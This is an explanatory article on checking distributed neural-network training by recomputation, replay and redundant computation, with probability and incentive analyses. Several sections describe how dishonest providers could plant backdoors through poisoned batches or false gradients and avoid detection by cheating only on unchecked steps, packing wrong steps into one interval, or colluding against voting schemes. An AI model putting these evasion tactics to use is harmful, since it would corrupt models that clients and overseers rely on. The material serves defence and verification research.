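# Verifying training workers by redundant recomputation and spot-check replay

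## What a training worker does and what it means to check it

Recomputation checks the machines that train a machine-learning model by repeating part of their work and comparing the two results. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the data traffic inside training clusters, estimates that training a model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take more than three years on a single graphics processor (GPU). Developers therefore spread training over hundreds or thousands of processors, and recomputation is needed because any of these can return a wrong result that ends up in the finished model.

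A buyer can check training without repeating it by testing the finished model on benchmarks, but the attack in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) changed a model's predictions on chosen inputs while leaving its overall benchmark performance nearly the same. A buyer can also demand a cryptographic proof that the training ran as specified, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing one with the best techniques of that time takes at least ten thousand times as much work as the computation itself. Redoing the training takes roughly as much work as the first run, and a verifier often needs to redo only a small part.

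A worker is a machine or group of accelerators that computes one share of each training step, and a worker-step is one worker's share of one step. The prover is the party whose training work is being checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it.

### One training step

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of a large set of numbers, its weights. Training begins with random weights, or with those of an existing model, and changes them a little at a time. In each step the program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The simplest update rule, stochastic gradient descent, moves each weight a short distance against its gradient:

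W(t) = W(t−1) − η · g(t)

Here W is all the weights together, g is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move.

Data parallelism divides this step among K workers. Each worker holds an identical copy of the weights and computes a gradient on only its own share of the batch. The workers then average their gradients through an exchange called AllReduce, which returns the same average to all of them. Each applies the same update, so the copies stay identical. If the shares are equal in size, the mean of the K gradients is, in principle, exactly the gradient of the whole batch. A demonstration with four shares in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) matched the single-device gradient to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error.

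Avesani and colleagues work through a small case with eight GPUs and a model of about 128 million weights. One step covers 524,288 tokens. Each worker processes 65,536 of them, in two passes of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and accumulates the gradient over both passes. It then contributes one two-byte number per weight to the average, for a total of 256 MB. The worker delivers nothing else for the step, and a worker that did no arithmetic could deliver a block of the same size.

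If one worker's gradient is wrong by e, the average is wrong by e/K, and all K workers apply the same wrong average. Their copies of the weights still agree, so comparing the copies doesn't reveal the error. Dividing by K also gives little protection against deliberate tampering, because a worker can shift the average by d by adding K·d to its own gradient, unless the operator limits how large a gradient may be. To find the error, somebody has to recompute that worker's gradient on the same share of the same batch.

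Large runs commonly use a more complex optimizer than the rule above. Adam, a standard choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. Arun and colleagues note that this optimizer state takes twice the space of the weights. A model with 8 billion weights at four bytes each therefore has 32 GB of weights and 64 GB of optimizer state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and, where needed, the optimizer state.

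The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split each copy of the model across a group of accelerators, dividing either the layers or the arithmetic inside each layer. They run many such groups in parallel on different data. The worker is then the whole group that holds one copy of the model.

### What must be fixed before a step can be repeated

Training has the form of a state machine. The state consists of the weights and the optimizer state, and each step carries one state into the next. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as a declared function f of the weights θ, the optimizer state s and the data batch d:

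f(θ(i), s(i), d(i)) = θ(i+1), s(i+1)

To repeat the step, a verifier needs all three inputs and an exact specification of f, which includes much more than the update formula. Su and colleagues have the client publish such a specification before training starts, and it contains most of the entries below.

| What the record must fix | Why the result depends on it |
| --- | --- |
| Starting weights | The gradient is a gradient at one particular set of weights |
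| Optimizer state | With Adam, the same gradient gives a different update after a different history |
| Batch: which examples, in what order, with what preprocessing | Other examples give another gradient |
| Random seeds | Many programs distort images or switch off parts of the network at random during training |
| Code and settings: architecture, loss function, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, rule for combining gradients | Together these make up f |
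| Numerical precision | Each format rounds differently at every operation |

How much of the table a verifier needs depends on the check. A worker's gradient does not depend on the optimizer state, so a verifier who repeats a single worker-step and compares gradients does not need that state. A verifier who replays training from one checkpoint to the next does need it, along with the shares of all K workers for every step in between, because each update uses the average of the workers' gradients.

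The training log, which records checkpoints, data order, random seeds and settings, makes such a repetition possible. Without it, a second run proves little. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck*, a framework for checking training in scientific work, that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end at different and equally valid models. But a short stretch of training repeated from a recorded state with recorded batches comes out the same except for rounding. These rounding differences make checking harder. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings on three types of GPU and still got diverging results.

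### Faults, laziness and sabotage

"Lazy" and "malicious" describe whoever controls a machine. The distinction between them matters because the cause of a wrong result determines how many worker-steps are wrong and how hard they are to recognize.

An accidental fault comes from a defective chip, a memory error or some other failure. Nobody chooses which step it affects or tries to hide it. Repeating the work on a different machine will usually expose it, but the same machine may make the same mistake again.

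A lazy provider wants the payment for training without the whole expense. Arun and colleagues describe a server that trains for less time than it claims and returns an approximate result. The shortcuts that Su and colleagues tested include dropping part of a batch, reusing an out-of-date gradient and computing in lower precision than agreed. The saving grows with the work left out, which helps the verifier. A provider that wants to cut its bill by a tenth by skipping steps has to skip about a tenth of them, and that leaves many wrong units to find.

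A saboteur wants a particular change in the model and may spend more on computation than an honest provider would. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an education start-up that pays a service to adapt a language model to its own teaching material. The service could slip in examples that spread misinformation, or plant a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs), to push a political agenda. The saboteur can keep such a change small and doesn't need to alter every training step. In one experiment, Su and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the acceptance rule and let it fit its manipulation within the permitted margin. Saboteurs who only want the training to fail are easier to notice, because the model visibly gets worse. Distributed computing researchers use the term "Byzantine" for a participant that may behave in any way at all, which covers all of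 these cases. A defence against Byzantine workers in general may therefore be much more than a cluster with faulty chips requires.

### Who chose the data and the starting point

The literature often treats an operator checking its own workers and an outsider checking a whole provider as the same situation. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a training log that a verifier can replay, and offers it for both. When a model owner hands out work to untrusted machines, the worker is the prover and the owner is the verifier. When two parties both claim to have trained a model, the claimed owner is the prover and a court or arbitrator is the verifier. In theory the procedure is much the same in both cases, but the two verifiers know different things.

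The operator chose the batch, the seed and the code, and knows which weights the worker started from, so only the output is in doubt. The operator can recompute any worker-step, and the worker cannot pick inputs to suit a forged output.

The outsider has a harder job because the provider chose the data and the starting weights, controlled every machine and wrote the log, so even the logged inputs are unverified claims. Jia and colleagues describe a thief who takes a finished model, trains it for a few more steps and presents the stolen weights as a lucky random start. Every step in the thief's log replays correctly. Their remedy is to test statistically whether the starting weights look like random draws, or to require a separate log for the model from which training began. An operator who supplied the starting weights does not need either check.

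Outsourced training falls between the two. In the schemes of Su and colleagues, Arun and colleagues, and Srivastava and colleagues, a client specifies the model, the data and the procedure, and the provider runs all the machines. The client knows the initial inputs but knows only what the provider reports about the intermediate states. An attack that depends on a convenient starting point is a serious threat to the outsider, a much smaller one to the client, and none to the operator. A result about forged logs therefore can't be applied to an operator's own cluster without first checking which party chose each input.

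### When the second computation happens

In redundant recomputation, the operator gives the same worker-step to two or more workers during training and compares what they return. In replay, the verifier later loads a checkpoint from the training log, reruns the logged steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. In a dispute-based scheme, two parties both run the training, and a referee recomputes the small piece of work where their records first differ, but only if they report different results.

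### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Replay and disputes both rely on records that the prover keeps, so the verifier must be sure that the prover does not rewrite them once checking begins. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, even a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash. A prover that publishes the hash of a checkpoint has therefore made a commitment, because it can reveal the checkpoint later but cannot swap it for another without detection. Hashing takes little time compared with training. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip, Arun and colleagues took around 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion weights.

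A Merkle tree commits to many checkpoints with one hash. Take four checkpoints, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function. The prover computes

- H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D);
- from these, X = H(H(A), H(B)) and Y = H(H(C), H(D));
- and finally the root, R = H(X, Y).

The prover publishes only R. If the verifier later wants to see C, the prover sends C along with H(D) and X. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get Y, combines X with Y and compares the outcome with R. If the prover had altered C after publishing R, the values would not match. The prover sends two hashes besides C here, and each doubling of the number of checkpoints adds one more, so for 1,024 checkpoints it sends ten, or 320 bytes. Su and colleagues also hash the position number together with each checkpoint, which prevents a prover from passing one checkpoint off as another.

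Hashes can't show whether two results are nearly equal, because even a slight difference produces unrelated hashes. Jia and colleagues decided against Merkle trees for this reason, since the verifier's recomputed weights differ slightly from the worker's. Later designs handle this in two ways. *SciCheck* and *OVIG* use the hash only to establish that a revealed checkpoint is the one the prover committed to, and then compare the numbers with a tolerance for rounding. *Verde* and the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues make the recomputation bit-exact (identical in every bit), so that comparing hashes is enough. In either case, a worker can commit to false data, and only recomputation can reveal that it is false.

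### What a matching result shows

When a recomputed result matches, it shows that the declared code, run on the declared inputs, gives the reported output for the units of work the verifier repeated. This can be strong evidence about the machines and the people who run them, but it is not evidence that the data or code are harmless. If the declared dataset contains poisoned examples that plant a backdoor, honest workers will compute correct gradients from them, the replay will match the log, and the model will still have the backdoor. Replay also misses backdoors already in the starting weights and mistakes in the training program, since the prover and verifier both use the same weights and program.

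Nguyen and colleagues limit their framework in much the same way. It verifies that a run followed the blueprint its author posted beforehand, but not how the author arrived at that blueprint. Scientists using it can explore off the record as much as they like, so a clean verdict on one run does not show what else the same machines trained. Some schemes are not meant to cover even all of the declared computation. Su and colleagues aim to detect only deviations that show up in the gradients beyond a calibrated margin, and they leave attacks on the optimizer state out of scope.

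Inspecting the data can close part of the gap. The certificates of Liu and Sharma let a verifier with access to the training data check whether a particular sample was used in training. That would catch a developer who trained on the test questions. It helps less against poisoning, because the verifier has to know which sample to check, and an accurately declared dataset can still contain examples that nobody has recognized as harmful.

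## The chance that a random check catches a wrong step

A verifier that repeats only part of a training run may miss the part that went wrong. This risk depends on how much the verifier checks and how many units of work are wrong. A unit is whatever the verifier repeats as a whole, such as one worker-step, one full training step or a longer stretch. The detection probability is the chance that the verifier selects at least one wrong unit and recognizes it as wrong.

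### Two formulas

Suppose a run has N units, k of them wrong, and the verifier draws q different units at random. C(N, q) is the number of ways to choose q units out of N. The verifier misses every wrong unit only if all q come from the N − k correct ones, which is true of C(N − k, q) of the possible draws. All draws are equally likely, so

detection probability = 1 − C(N − k, q) / C(N, q)

If two of ten units are wrong and a verifier checks three at random, the chance of missing both wrong units is 8/10 · 7/9 · 6/8, or 47%, so the chance of catching at least one is 53%. If only one unit is wrong, the chance of catching it is q/N, where q is the number of units checked and N is the total number of units.

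In the other common design, the verifier decides about each unit separately and checks it with a fixed probability p, the audit fraction. Liu and Sharma sample training steps for replay in this way. A check can also fail to recognize a wrong result, for instance because the error is smaller than the difference the verifier tolerates. If a check recognizes a wrong unit with probability d, then a wrong unit escapes with probability 1 − pd. With independent checks,

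detection probability = 1 − (1 − pd)^k

The two designs have nearly the same chance of catching a wrong step when they check the same share of the work. If a verifier checks 100 of 10,000 units and 299 are wrong, the first formula gives 95.3% and the second gives 95.0%. The table uses the second formula, with d = 1.

| Wrong units (k) | p = 0.01% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
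| 5 | 0.05% | 4.9% | 41% |
| 69 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 250 | 2.5% | 92% | over 99.99% |
| 299 | 2.9% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 30,000 | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The verifier has a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong unit when there are about 3/(pd) of them, where p is the fraction of units audited and d is the chance that the check recognizes a wrong unit it examines. At an audit fraction of 1%, that takes 299 wrong units if the check recognizes every one it examines, and 598 if it recognizes only half.

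The number of checks needed depends heavily on whether the number of wrong steps grows with the length of the run. If a provider skips a tenth of all steps, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one skipped step, whether the run has a thousand steps or a million. If only five steps are wrong, the verifier has to check 45% of the run, whatever its length, to have the same chance of catching one.

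### One bad worker among ten thousand

Suppose one worker in a cluster of 10,000 returns a wrong gradient at every step. After each step, the operator picks one worker at random and recomputes its share, which adds 0.01% to the arithmetic. Each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selecting the faulty worker, so the operator has a 50% chance of finding it after about 6,900 steps and a 95% chance after about 30,000. If the operator rechecks 100 workers per step, the chance reaches 95% after 299 steps.

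A worker can also cheat only now and then. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) analyses a scheme in which the operator checks all workers in randomly chosen steps. If the operator checks each step with probability p and a worker tampers with a share a of its steps, the worker stays unidentified after t steps with probability at most (1 − pa)^t. A worker that cheats in one step out of a hundred thus goes unidentified for about a hundred times as long as one that always cheats, but it completes roughly the same number of wrong steps before the operator finds it.

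The calculations so far assume that every alarm is real. When the comparison has to tolerate rounding, the check also rejects some honest work. The false rejection rate is the share of honest work it rejects. Su and colleagues set their acceptance limits from the first 100 steps of each of four training jobs, then checked 3,000 honest steps per job. The highest false rejection rate among the four was 0.433%. At that rate, the cluster operator's 30,000 checks would produce about 130 false alarms. The bad worker would cause only three alarms on average, so roughly one alarm in 44 would be real.

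The operator cannot dismiss a worker on such evidence, but can run ten more checks on each accused worker, which takes only about 1,300 checks in all. The bad worker fails all ten, while an honest one passes all ten 96% of the time and almost never fails more than one or two. This works only if false rejections occur at random. An honest machine whose chip rounds in an unusual way could fail repeatedly, and a worker that cheated once would pass the extra checks. In both cases the operator has to rerun the disputed worker-step, preferably on several kinds of hardware.

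False alarms matter more when a provider loses its whole payment over one failed check. Su and colleagues compute the risk of a false alarm with the first formula, replacing k with the number of honest units that would fail. If four of 1,000 honest units would fail and the verifier draws 50, an honest provider fails the audit 19% of the time. For their payment rules, they assume a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for the whole audit. When they reused one set of acceptance limits on other datasets, settings and GPUs, they measured an average rate of 0.055% per unit. At that average, the false-alarm rate for an audit of just ten units exceeds the assumed 0.5%.

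### How few wrong steps an attack needs

If all the damage is in one unit, the detection probability equals the audit fraction. Without a limit on gradient size, a single worker-step may be enough for sabotage. Such an attack escapes 99 times out of 100 at an audit fraction of 1%, and 9,999 times out of 10,000 in the cluster above. A size limit raises k by forcing the attacker to spread the change over more steps, though it detects nothing by itself.

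An attacker can also lower the chance of detection by choosing where to put the wrong steps. The natural unit of replay is an interval, the run of steps between two stored checkpoints, and its length in steps is the stride. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps has a stride of 100, which makes 1,000 intervals, and the verifier replays ten of them at random. If 100 wrong steps are spread over 100 different intervals, the verifier has a 65% chance of catching at least one. An attacker who knows the stride can pack all 100 into one interval, which lowers that chance to 1% for the same amount of replay.

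Experiments with poisoned training data give some idea of how small k can be in practice. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a few documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They tested how many of these documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest model saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

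These figures are numbers of documents, while the detection formulas use k, the number of wrong units. If the poisoned documents are in the declared dataset, every worker processes them correctly and k is zero. Steps are wrong only when a provider or a worker adds documents that the declared batches do not contain, and k then depends on how those documents are spread across steps. If a provider puts each of 250 documents into a different step, 250 steps are wrong, and a verifier who checks 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one. But the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, and one step in the small eight-GPU cluster that Avesani and colleagues describe covers 524,288 tokens, so the provider could fit all 250 into a single batch and make only one step wrong.

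The attack probably would not still work in that form. In tests on Pythia, an openly published language model, Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained a higher share of them. They suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text. When they filled whole batches of 1,024 sequences with poison, to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger, about four batches produced a strong backdoor. This was true whether the model had first seen 35,000 clean batches or 142,000, out of 143,000 steps in the full training run. For a provider that controls every machine, k could then be 4, and a verifier who replays 1% of the steps would have a 3.9% chance of noticing. Four such batches take 4,096 poisoned sequences, which a provider that invents its own text can easily produce.

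A single worker in an operator's cluster controls only its own share of a batch, so fully poisoning a step would require all the workers to collude. Each of their shares would then be a wrong worker-step that the operator might recheck. With a thousand workers, four such steps contain 4,000 wrong worker-steps, and at an audit fraction of 1% the operator would almost certainly catch at least one. But a worker that writes its gradient directly is not limited to gradients that real documents could produce. Souly and colleagues did not study such attackers, who might need fewer than the four batches in their study.

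### When the worker can foresee the check

Both formulas assume that the verifier's choice of units is independent of which units are wrong. A verifier that replays every hundredth step checks 1% of the run, but it will never catch a provider that knows the pattern and cheats only on the steps in between. A provider that can read or guess the random seed used to select the sample can evade the check in the same way. Su and colleagues therefore draw the sample only after the provider has committed to its log.

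In a running cluster, a worker may recognize which units are being checked and cheat only on the others. The audit fraction for the units on which it cheats is then zero, whatever the overall fraction is. An operator makes this easier by announcing duplicates in advance or always sending them to the same reserved machines. In Gupta and Vaidya's scheme, workers submit their gradients before the coordinating machine decides whether to check the step, so a cheating worker cannot base its gradient on that decision. The workers that do the rechecking know they are part of a check, so the scheme assigns each piece of work to enough of them to include an honest one.

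Gupta and Vaidya also propose making checks more likely when the current loss is high. This is suited to catching an attacker who wants the training to fail, but much less to catching a careful saboteur, since a backdoor probably hardly changes the loss. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model with the clean one on standard tests and found no significant difference. Checks would also be least likely towards the end of training, when the loss is lower and a backdoor has the least time to fade.

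### Spot-checking in volunteer computing

Researchers faced the problem of untrusted workers long before it arose with large neural networks. SETI@home sent radio telescope data to volunteers' home computers, which searched it for signs of extraterrestrial life. Volunteers earned only points on a public ranking, yet some cheated. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes one user who wrote an "optimized" program whose results the official program could not reproduce. Another modified version did no computation and sent back invented results.

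Sarmenta, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied defences on a volunteer computing system called Bayanihan, including voting among several volunteers, spot-checking, and a combination that uses estimates of each volunteer's credibility to decide how much redundancy a result needs. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* compares their error rates and the extra work they require. Voting reduces the error rate exponentially as the number of copies grows, but all the work has to be done at least twice. Spot-checking adds only a fraction of the original computing time, but the error rate falls only in inverse proportion to the amount of work.

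The inverse proportion follows from the second formula if an operator who catches a worker throws out everything that worker has done. A worker with k wrong units gets them all accepted with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected number of accepted wrong units is k(1 − p)^k. This is largest when k is about 1/p. At an audit fraction of 1%, a worker gets the most errors accepted by submitting about 100 wrong units, which all go undetected 37% of the time, for an average of about 37 accepted errors. This number doesn't depend on the length of the job. In a job of a million units, 37 errors are a negligible share, which is acceptable in a search through telescope data. In training, the experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest that the absolute number matters much more than the share, so 37 wrong steps may be several times what a saboteur needs.

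The stronger of Golle and Mironov's (2001) schemes lets participants prove, with high probability, that they did most of their assigned work. This is enough to justify paying them, but the remaining work could still contain a harmful result. The weaker scheme aims only to make cheating unprofitable.

### When cheating does not pay

Let R be the payment for the whole job and L the fine after a failed check. Let S be the cost that cheating saves, V any private benefit the cheater draws from an accepted wrong result, and P the detection probability. Leave false alarms aside for the moment. If honest training costs C, an honest provider earns R − C. A cheating provider pays only C − S for its computing. It collects R + V if it escapes and loses L if it does not, so it expects

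(1 − P)(R + V) − P · L − (C − S)

Honesty pays better when

P · (R + L) > S + (1 − P) · V

The left side is what a cheater stands to lose through detection, and the right side is what it stands to gain by cheating. Su and colleagues derive the same condition with P − η in place of P on the left, where η is the chance that an honest provider fails the audit. This is somewhat stricter than necessary if P counts only genuine detections, because a provider that cheats in a few units also risks a false alarm on the units it computes honestly.

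For a purely lazy provider, V is zero and the condition is easy to meet. Suppose the provider skips k of N units and the verifier checks one at random. The probability of detection is k/N, and the provider saves about k/N of the training cost C, so the condition becomes R + L > C for every k. One reliable check is therefore enough to deter such a provider if the client pays more than C for the training and nothing after a failed check. This assumes that the provider cares only about its average profit and that the check never misses a wrong unit, so a real client would want some margin.

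Checks deter cheating less when workers are paid separately for every small job, because a failed check then forfeits only that payment. Belenkiy and colleagues show that the ratio of fine to reward must be at least (1 − P)/P, where P is the chance of detection, to make cheating unprofitable even for a worker that does no computation. With a 50% chance of detection the fine has to equal the reward, and with 1% it has to be 99 times the reward. The worker must have enough credit to cover the fine before it can take the job, so rare checks exclude workers who cannot afford the deposit. They also point out that a lazy worker may simply guess. If almost no stretch of telescope data contains a signal, "no" is nearly always correct, and checking a correct guess does not expose the worker. A gradient with millions of entries can't be guessed so easily, though a gradient left over from an earlier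 step may be close enough to pass a loose comparison.

A saboteur has a large V, and S may even be negative because the manipulation takes extra work. Suppose a client pays $100,000 for a training job and a backdoor is worth $1 million to the provider. If the provider needs five wrong steps and the verifier replays 1% of all steps, the detection probability is 4.9%, and the fine would have to exceed about $19 million. At a detection probability of 50%, $900,000 would be enough. Few providers would deposit $19 million for a $100,000 job. If the backdoor serves a political aim, nobody can reliably estimate V.

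Belenkiy and colleagues treat malicious workers separately because they don't need a profit. They only have to remain solvent, so fines just limit how often they can cheat. With a detection probability of 1% and a fine of 500 times the reward, a malicious worker can return wrong results up to a fifth of the time and still break even. Five poisoned steps out of 143,000 are 0.0035% of a run, far below that limit. Dismissing the worker after its first proven offence is a better defence, but it comes too late if the harmful steps have already been accepted.

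Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, defend the assumption that attackers seek their own advantage. They argue that participants in decentralized machine learning earn rewards for accepted contributions, which leads them to seek profit rather than arbitrary disruption. This is plausible where payment is the only thing at stake, but an attacker with an interest in how the finished model behaves may rationally choose to cheat.

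### Catching a worker and undoing the harm

A successful check identifies a bad worker but does not repair the model. In the cluster example, the operator needs 10,000 steps on average to find the worker that is always wrong. Every version of the weights produced since that worker's first wrong gradient depends on that gradient.

Some schemes check a step before applying its update, which protects only the steps they check. Gupta and Vaidya calculate the probability that a faulty update is applied while the bad workers remain unidentified. If f bad workers each tamper with a share a of their steps, and the operator checks a share p of all steps, this probability is (1 − (1 − a)^f)(1 − p). For example, if three workers each tamper with 10% of their steps and the operator checks 10% of all steps, they would spoil about 24% of the updates until the operator identifies the first of them.

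Gupta and Vaidya do not consider this a lasting problem. They argue that training converges from any starting point, so a worker that eventually stops cheating does not harm the learning process. They are assuming that training continues long enough and that the point it reaches has none of the effects the attacker wanted. Neither assumption is certain for a neural network, which can do its ordinary task equally well with or without a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained a Pythia model on five poisoned batches and then on clean data for the remaining 1,000 or so steps of its schedule, and the backdoor faded only slowly. Their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning, but they note that an earlier study, with larger models and a different training method, found backdoors that did.

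To be sure of undoing the harm, the operator must retrain from a checkpoint older than the first wrong step, which is probably earlier than the one the check found. If a chip broke at some point and stayed broken, the operator can narrow down when it failed by testing the worker's share at a checkpoint halfway back, then repeatedly halving the remaining stretch. This search doesn't work if the worker cheats only now and then, because its wrong steps are mixed with correct ones. Although rechecking the worker's entire history would take little computation (10,000 of its steps take as much arithmetic as one step of the whole cluster), each recomputation needs the weights from that step, and the operator has these only at checkpoints. The safe choice is then a checkpoint from before the worker joined.

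The audit fraction therefore also determines how long the operator has to keep old checkpoints. If the operator in the example wants a 95% chance of still having a clean checkpoint when it catches a worker that gets every step wrong, it must keep checkpoints going back 30,000 steps with one recheck per step, or about 300 steps with a hundred. If the worker cheats in only one step out of a hundred, both figures grow a hundredfold. The larger becomes 3 million steps, which is more than twenty times the length of Pythia's training run.

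## Giving the same work to several workers

If an operator compares several copies of each gradient before updating the weights, a wrong gradient never reaches the model, so the operator does not have to go back to an old checkpoint. However, the cluster has to do the same arithmetic several times. Researchers have proposed designs ranging from a dozen copies of every gradient to a second copy of a small random share. Designs that repeat less work depend more heavily on assumptions about how many workers are dishonest and what they know.

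### How many copies are enough

Suppose that at most f workers in the cluster are dishonest and that they can agree on their false results. For simplicity, let f = 2 and let the gradient be a single number whose true value is 5.

- With two copies, both may come from dishonest workers. They both report 7, and the operator sees a match.
- With three copies, at least one comes from an honest worker. If all three agree, the value must be right. If the reports are 7, 7 and 5, the operator knows that something is wrong, but a majority vote would pick the false value.
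- With five copies, at least three are honest, and 5 wins the vote.

In general, f + 1 copies of a piece of work are enough to detect cheating by up to f dishonest workers, and 2f + 1 are enough to outvote them. Here f is the number of dishonest workers in the whole cluster, because in the worst case they are all assigned the same piece of work. Outvoting ten dishonest workers therefore requires 21 copies of every piece, whether the cluster has 30 workers or 10,000.

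### DRACO: outvoting the attackers at every step

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) prove in *DRACO* that 2f + 1 is also the minimum if a central server has to recover the exact sum of the gradients from a single round of answers. Their simpler design divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1. All workers in a group compute the same gradients and send in the sum. The server takes the majority value from each group and adds up these majority values. A second design arranges the gradients in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 neighbouring ones. Each worker returns one weighted combination of its gradients, and the server uses these combinations to work out who sent a false result.

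Either way, training produces the same model as it would without attackers, even if the attackers collude and know the defence. This rules out both crude sabotage and subtle backdoors injected through false gradients.

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 rented machines, with one, three or five of them acting as attackers at each step. The attackers sent either a constant vector or their true gradient reversed and multiplied by 100. Ordinary training could fail with a single attacker. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the average with a geometric median, which a few extreme values cannot pull far. Under reversed gradients, an image classifier trained this way never reached 90% accuracy, while one trained with DRACO did.

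Tolerating five attackers takes eleven copies of the work. For ResNet-152, a large image classifier of the time, this raised the arithmetic in each step from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds. The whole step rose only from about 30 to 68 seconds, because the machines spent most of their time sending gradients over a slow network. On a cluster that spends most of its time on arithmetic, each step would take nearly eleven times as long. Another test used 15 workers and tolerated seven attackers, which takes 15 copies, so every worker had to process the whole batch instead of a share of it.

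### Aspis: spreading three copies over many groups

*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes Aspis, a scheme that lets some false gradients through but is meant to keep their number small by having several workers, typically three, compute each gradient. Aspis splits the batch into as many parts as there are possible trios of workers and gives each part to a different trio. Seven workers form 35 trios, so there are 35 parts. Each worker processes 15 parts, and any two workers have five in common.

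After each step, the server compares every pair of workers on the parts they share and links them if they agree on all of those parts. Honest workers always agree, so they are all linked to one another. A dishonest worker that falsifies everything is not linked to any honest worker. The server then looks for the largest set of workers that are all linked to one another. If there is only one such set, the server trusts it and ignores the other workers.

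Colluders can defeat this by choosing whom to contradict. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 are dishonest. They falsify a part only if at least two of them hold it and worker 7 does not, so they never contradict worker 7. The server then finds two sets of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and cannot tell which is honest. It falls back on a majority vote for each part, followed by a median over all parts. The colluders win the vote on ten of the 35 parts: nine that two of them share with worker 4, 5 or 6, and one that all three hold.

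Konstantinidis and colleagues prove that with three copies of each part, f colluders can corrupt at most ½ · C(2f, 3) parts, whatever strategy they use. Three colluders among 15 workers can therefore corrupt at most ten of the 455 parts, or 2.2% of the gradients, compared with 20% without any copies.

How the copies are distributed among workers matters as much as the copying itself. DETOX, an earlier design, also makes three copies but sorts the workers into separate groups of three, so two colluders in the same group decide that group's vote. Four well-placed colluders among 15 workers control two of the five groups, or 40% of the gradients, compared with 27% if there were no copies.

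In a test with 15 workers training ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, two or four colluders shifted their gradients by amounts within the normal spread. Aspis ended with at least 35% higher accuracy on average than a plain median or DETOX. However, Aspis needs a separate part of the batch for every trio of workers, so a hundred workers need a batch of at least 161,700 examples, which can make training slower or the model worse. A variant, Aspis+, needs only seven parts for seven workers and reshuffles the assignments at every step. It found all attackers within about five steps in the experiments, but it assumes that the attackers are randomly selected and stay the same for a while.

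### Copies only in randomly chosen steps

Gupta and Vaidya begin with a scheme in which f + 1 workers compute each gradient, where f is the maximum number of dishonest workers. This is enough to detect a false gradient. If the copies differ, the server gives the same data to f more workers, and a vote among the 2f + 1 copies identifies the correct gradient and the workers that sent false ones. Dishonest workers can force this extra computation in at most f steps, because each time at least one of them is removed.

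Their example has three workers, one of them dishonest, and three data points with gradients g1, g2 and g3. Each worker computes two gradients but sends only one combination:

- Worker 1 sends g1 + 2·g2.
- Worker 2 sends g3 − g2.
- Worker 3 sends −g1 − 2·g3.

Any two of these messages determine the total. If the gradients are 1, 2 and 3, the honest messages are 5, 1 and −7, and all three pairs give a total of 6. If worker 3 sends −5 instead, the pairs give 6, 4 and 5. The disagreement shows that one worker sent a false message but not which one, so the server has each worker compute the gradient it has not yet computed and takes a vote.

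The server can also settle a disagreement between workers by doing a little computation itself, as *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) shows. Suppose two workers are given the same four gradients to compute, whose true values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they report totals of 2 and 10. The server asks both for the sum of the first two, and both answer 3. It then asks for the third, and both answer 3 again. Their totals therefore imply different values for the fourth, −4 and 4, so the server computes that gradient itself and learns which worker lied. Each round halves the number of gradients in dispute, so 10,000 gradients take about 14 rounds. With ten dishonest workers, eleven copies of each gradient are enough, and the server computes at most ten gradients itself.

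Both schemes still copy all the work at every step. Gupta and Vaidya's randomized version does so only now and then:

1. Each worker computes the gradient on its own share of the batch and sends it in, as in ordinary training.
2. When all gradients have arrived, the server decides with probability p to check the step. Otherwise it updates the weights straight away.
3. In a checked step, the server gives each share to f further workers, which makes f + 1 copies.
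4. If the copies of a share differ, f more workers recompute it and the majority decides.
5. The server expels the workers that sent false gradients, lowers f accordingly and goes on to the next step.

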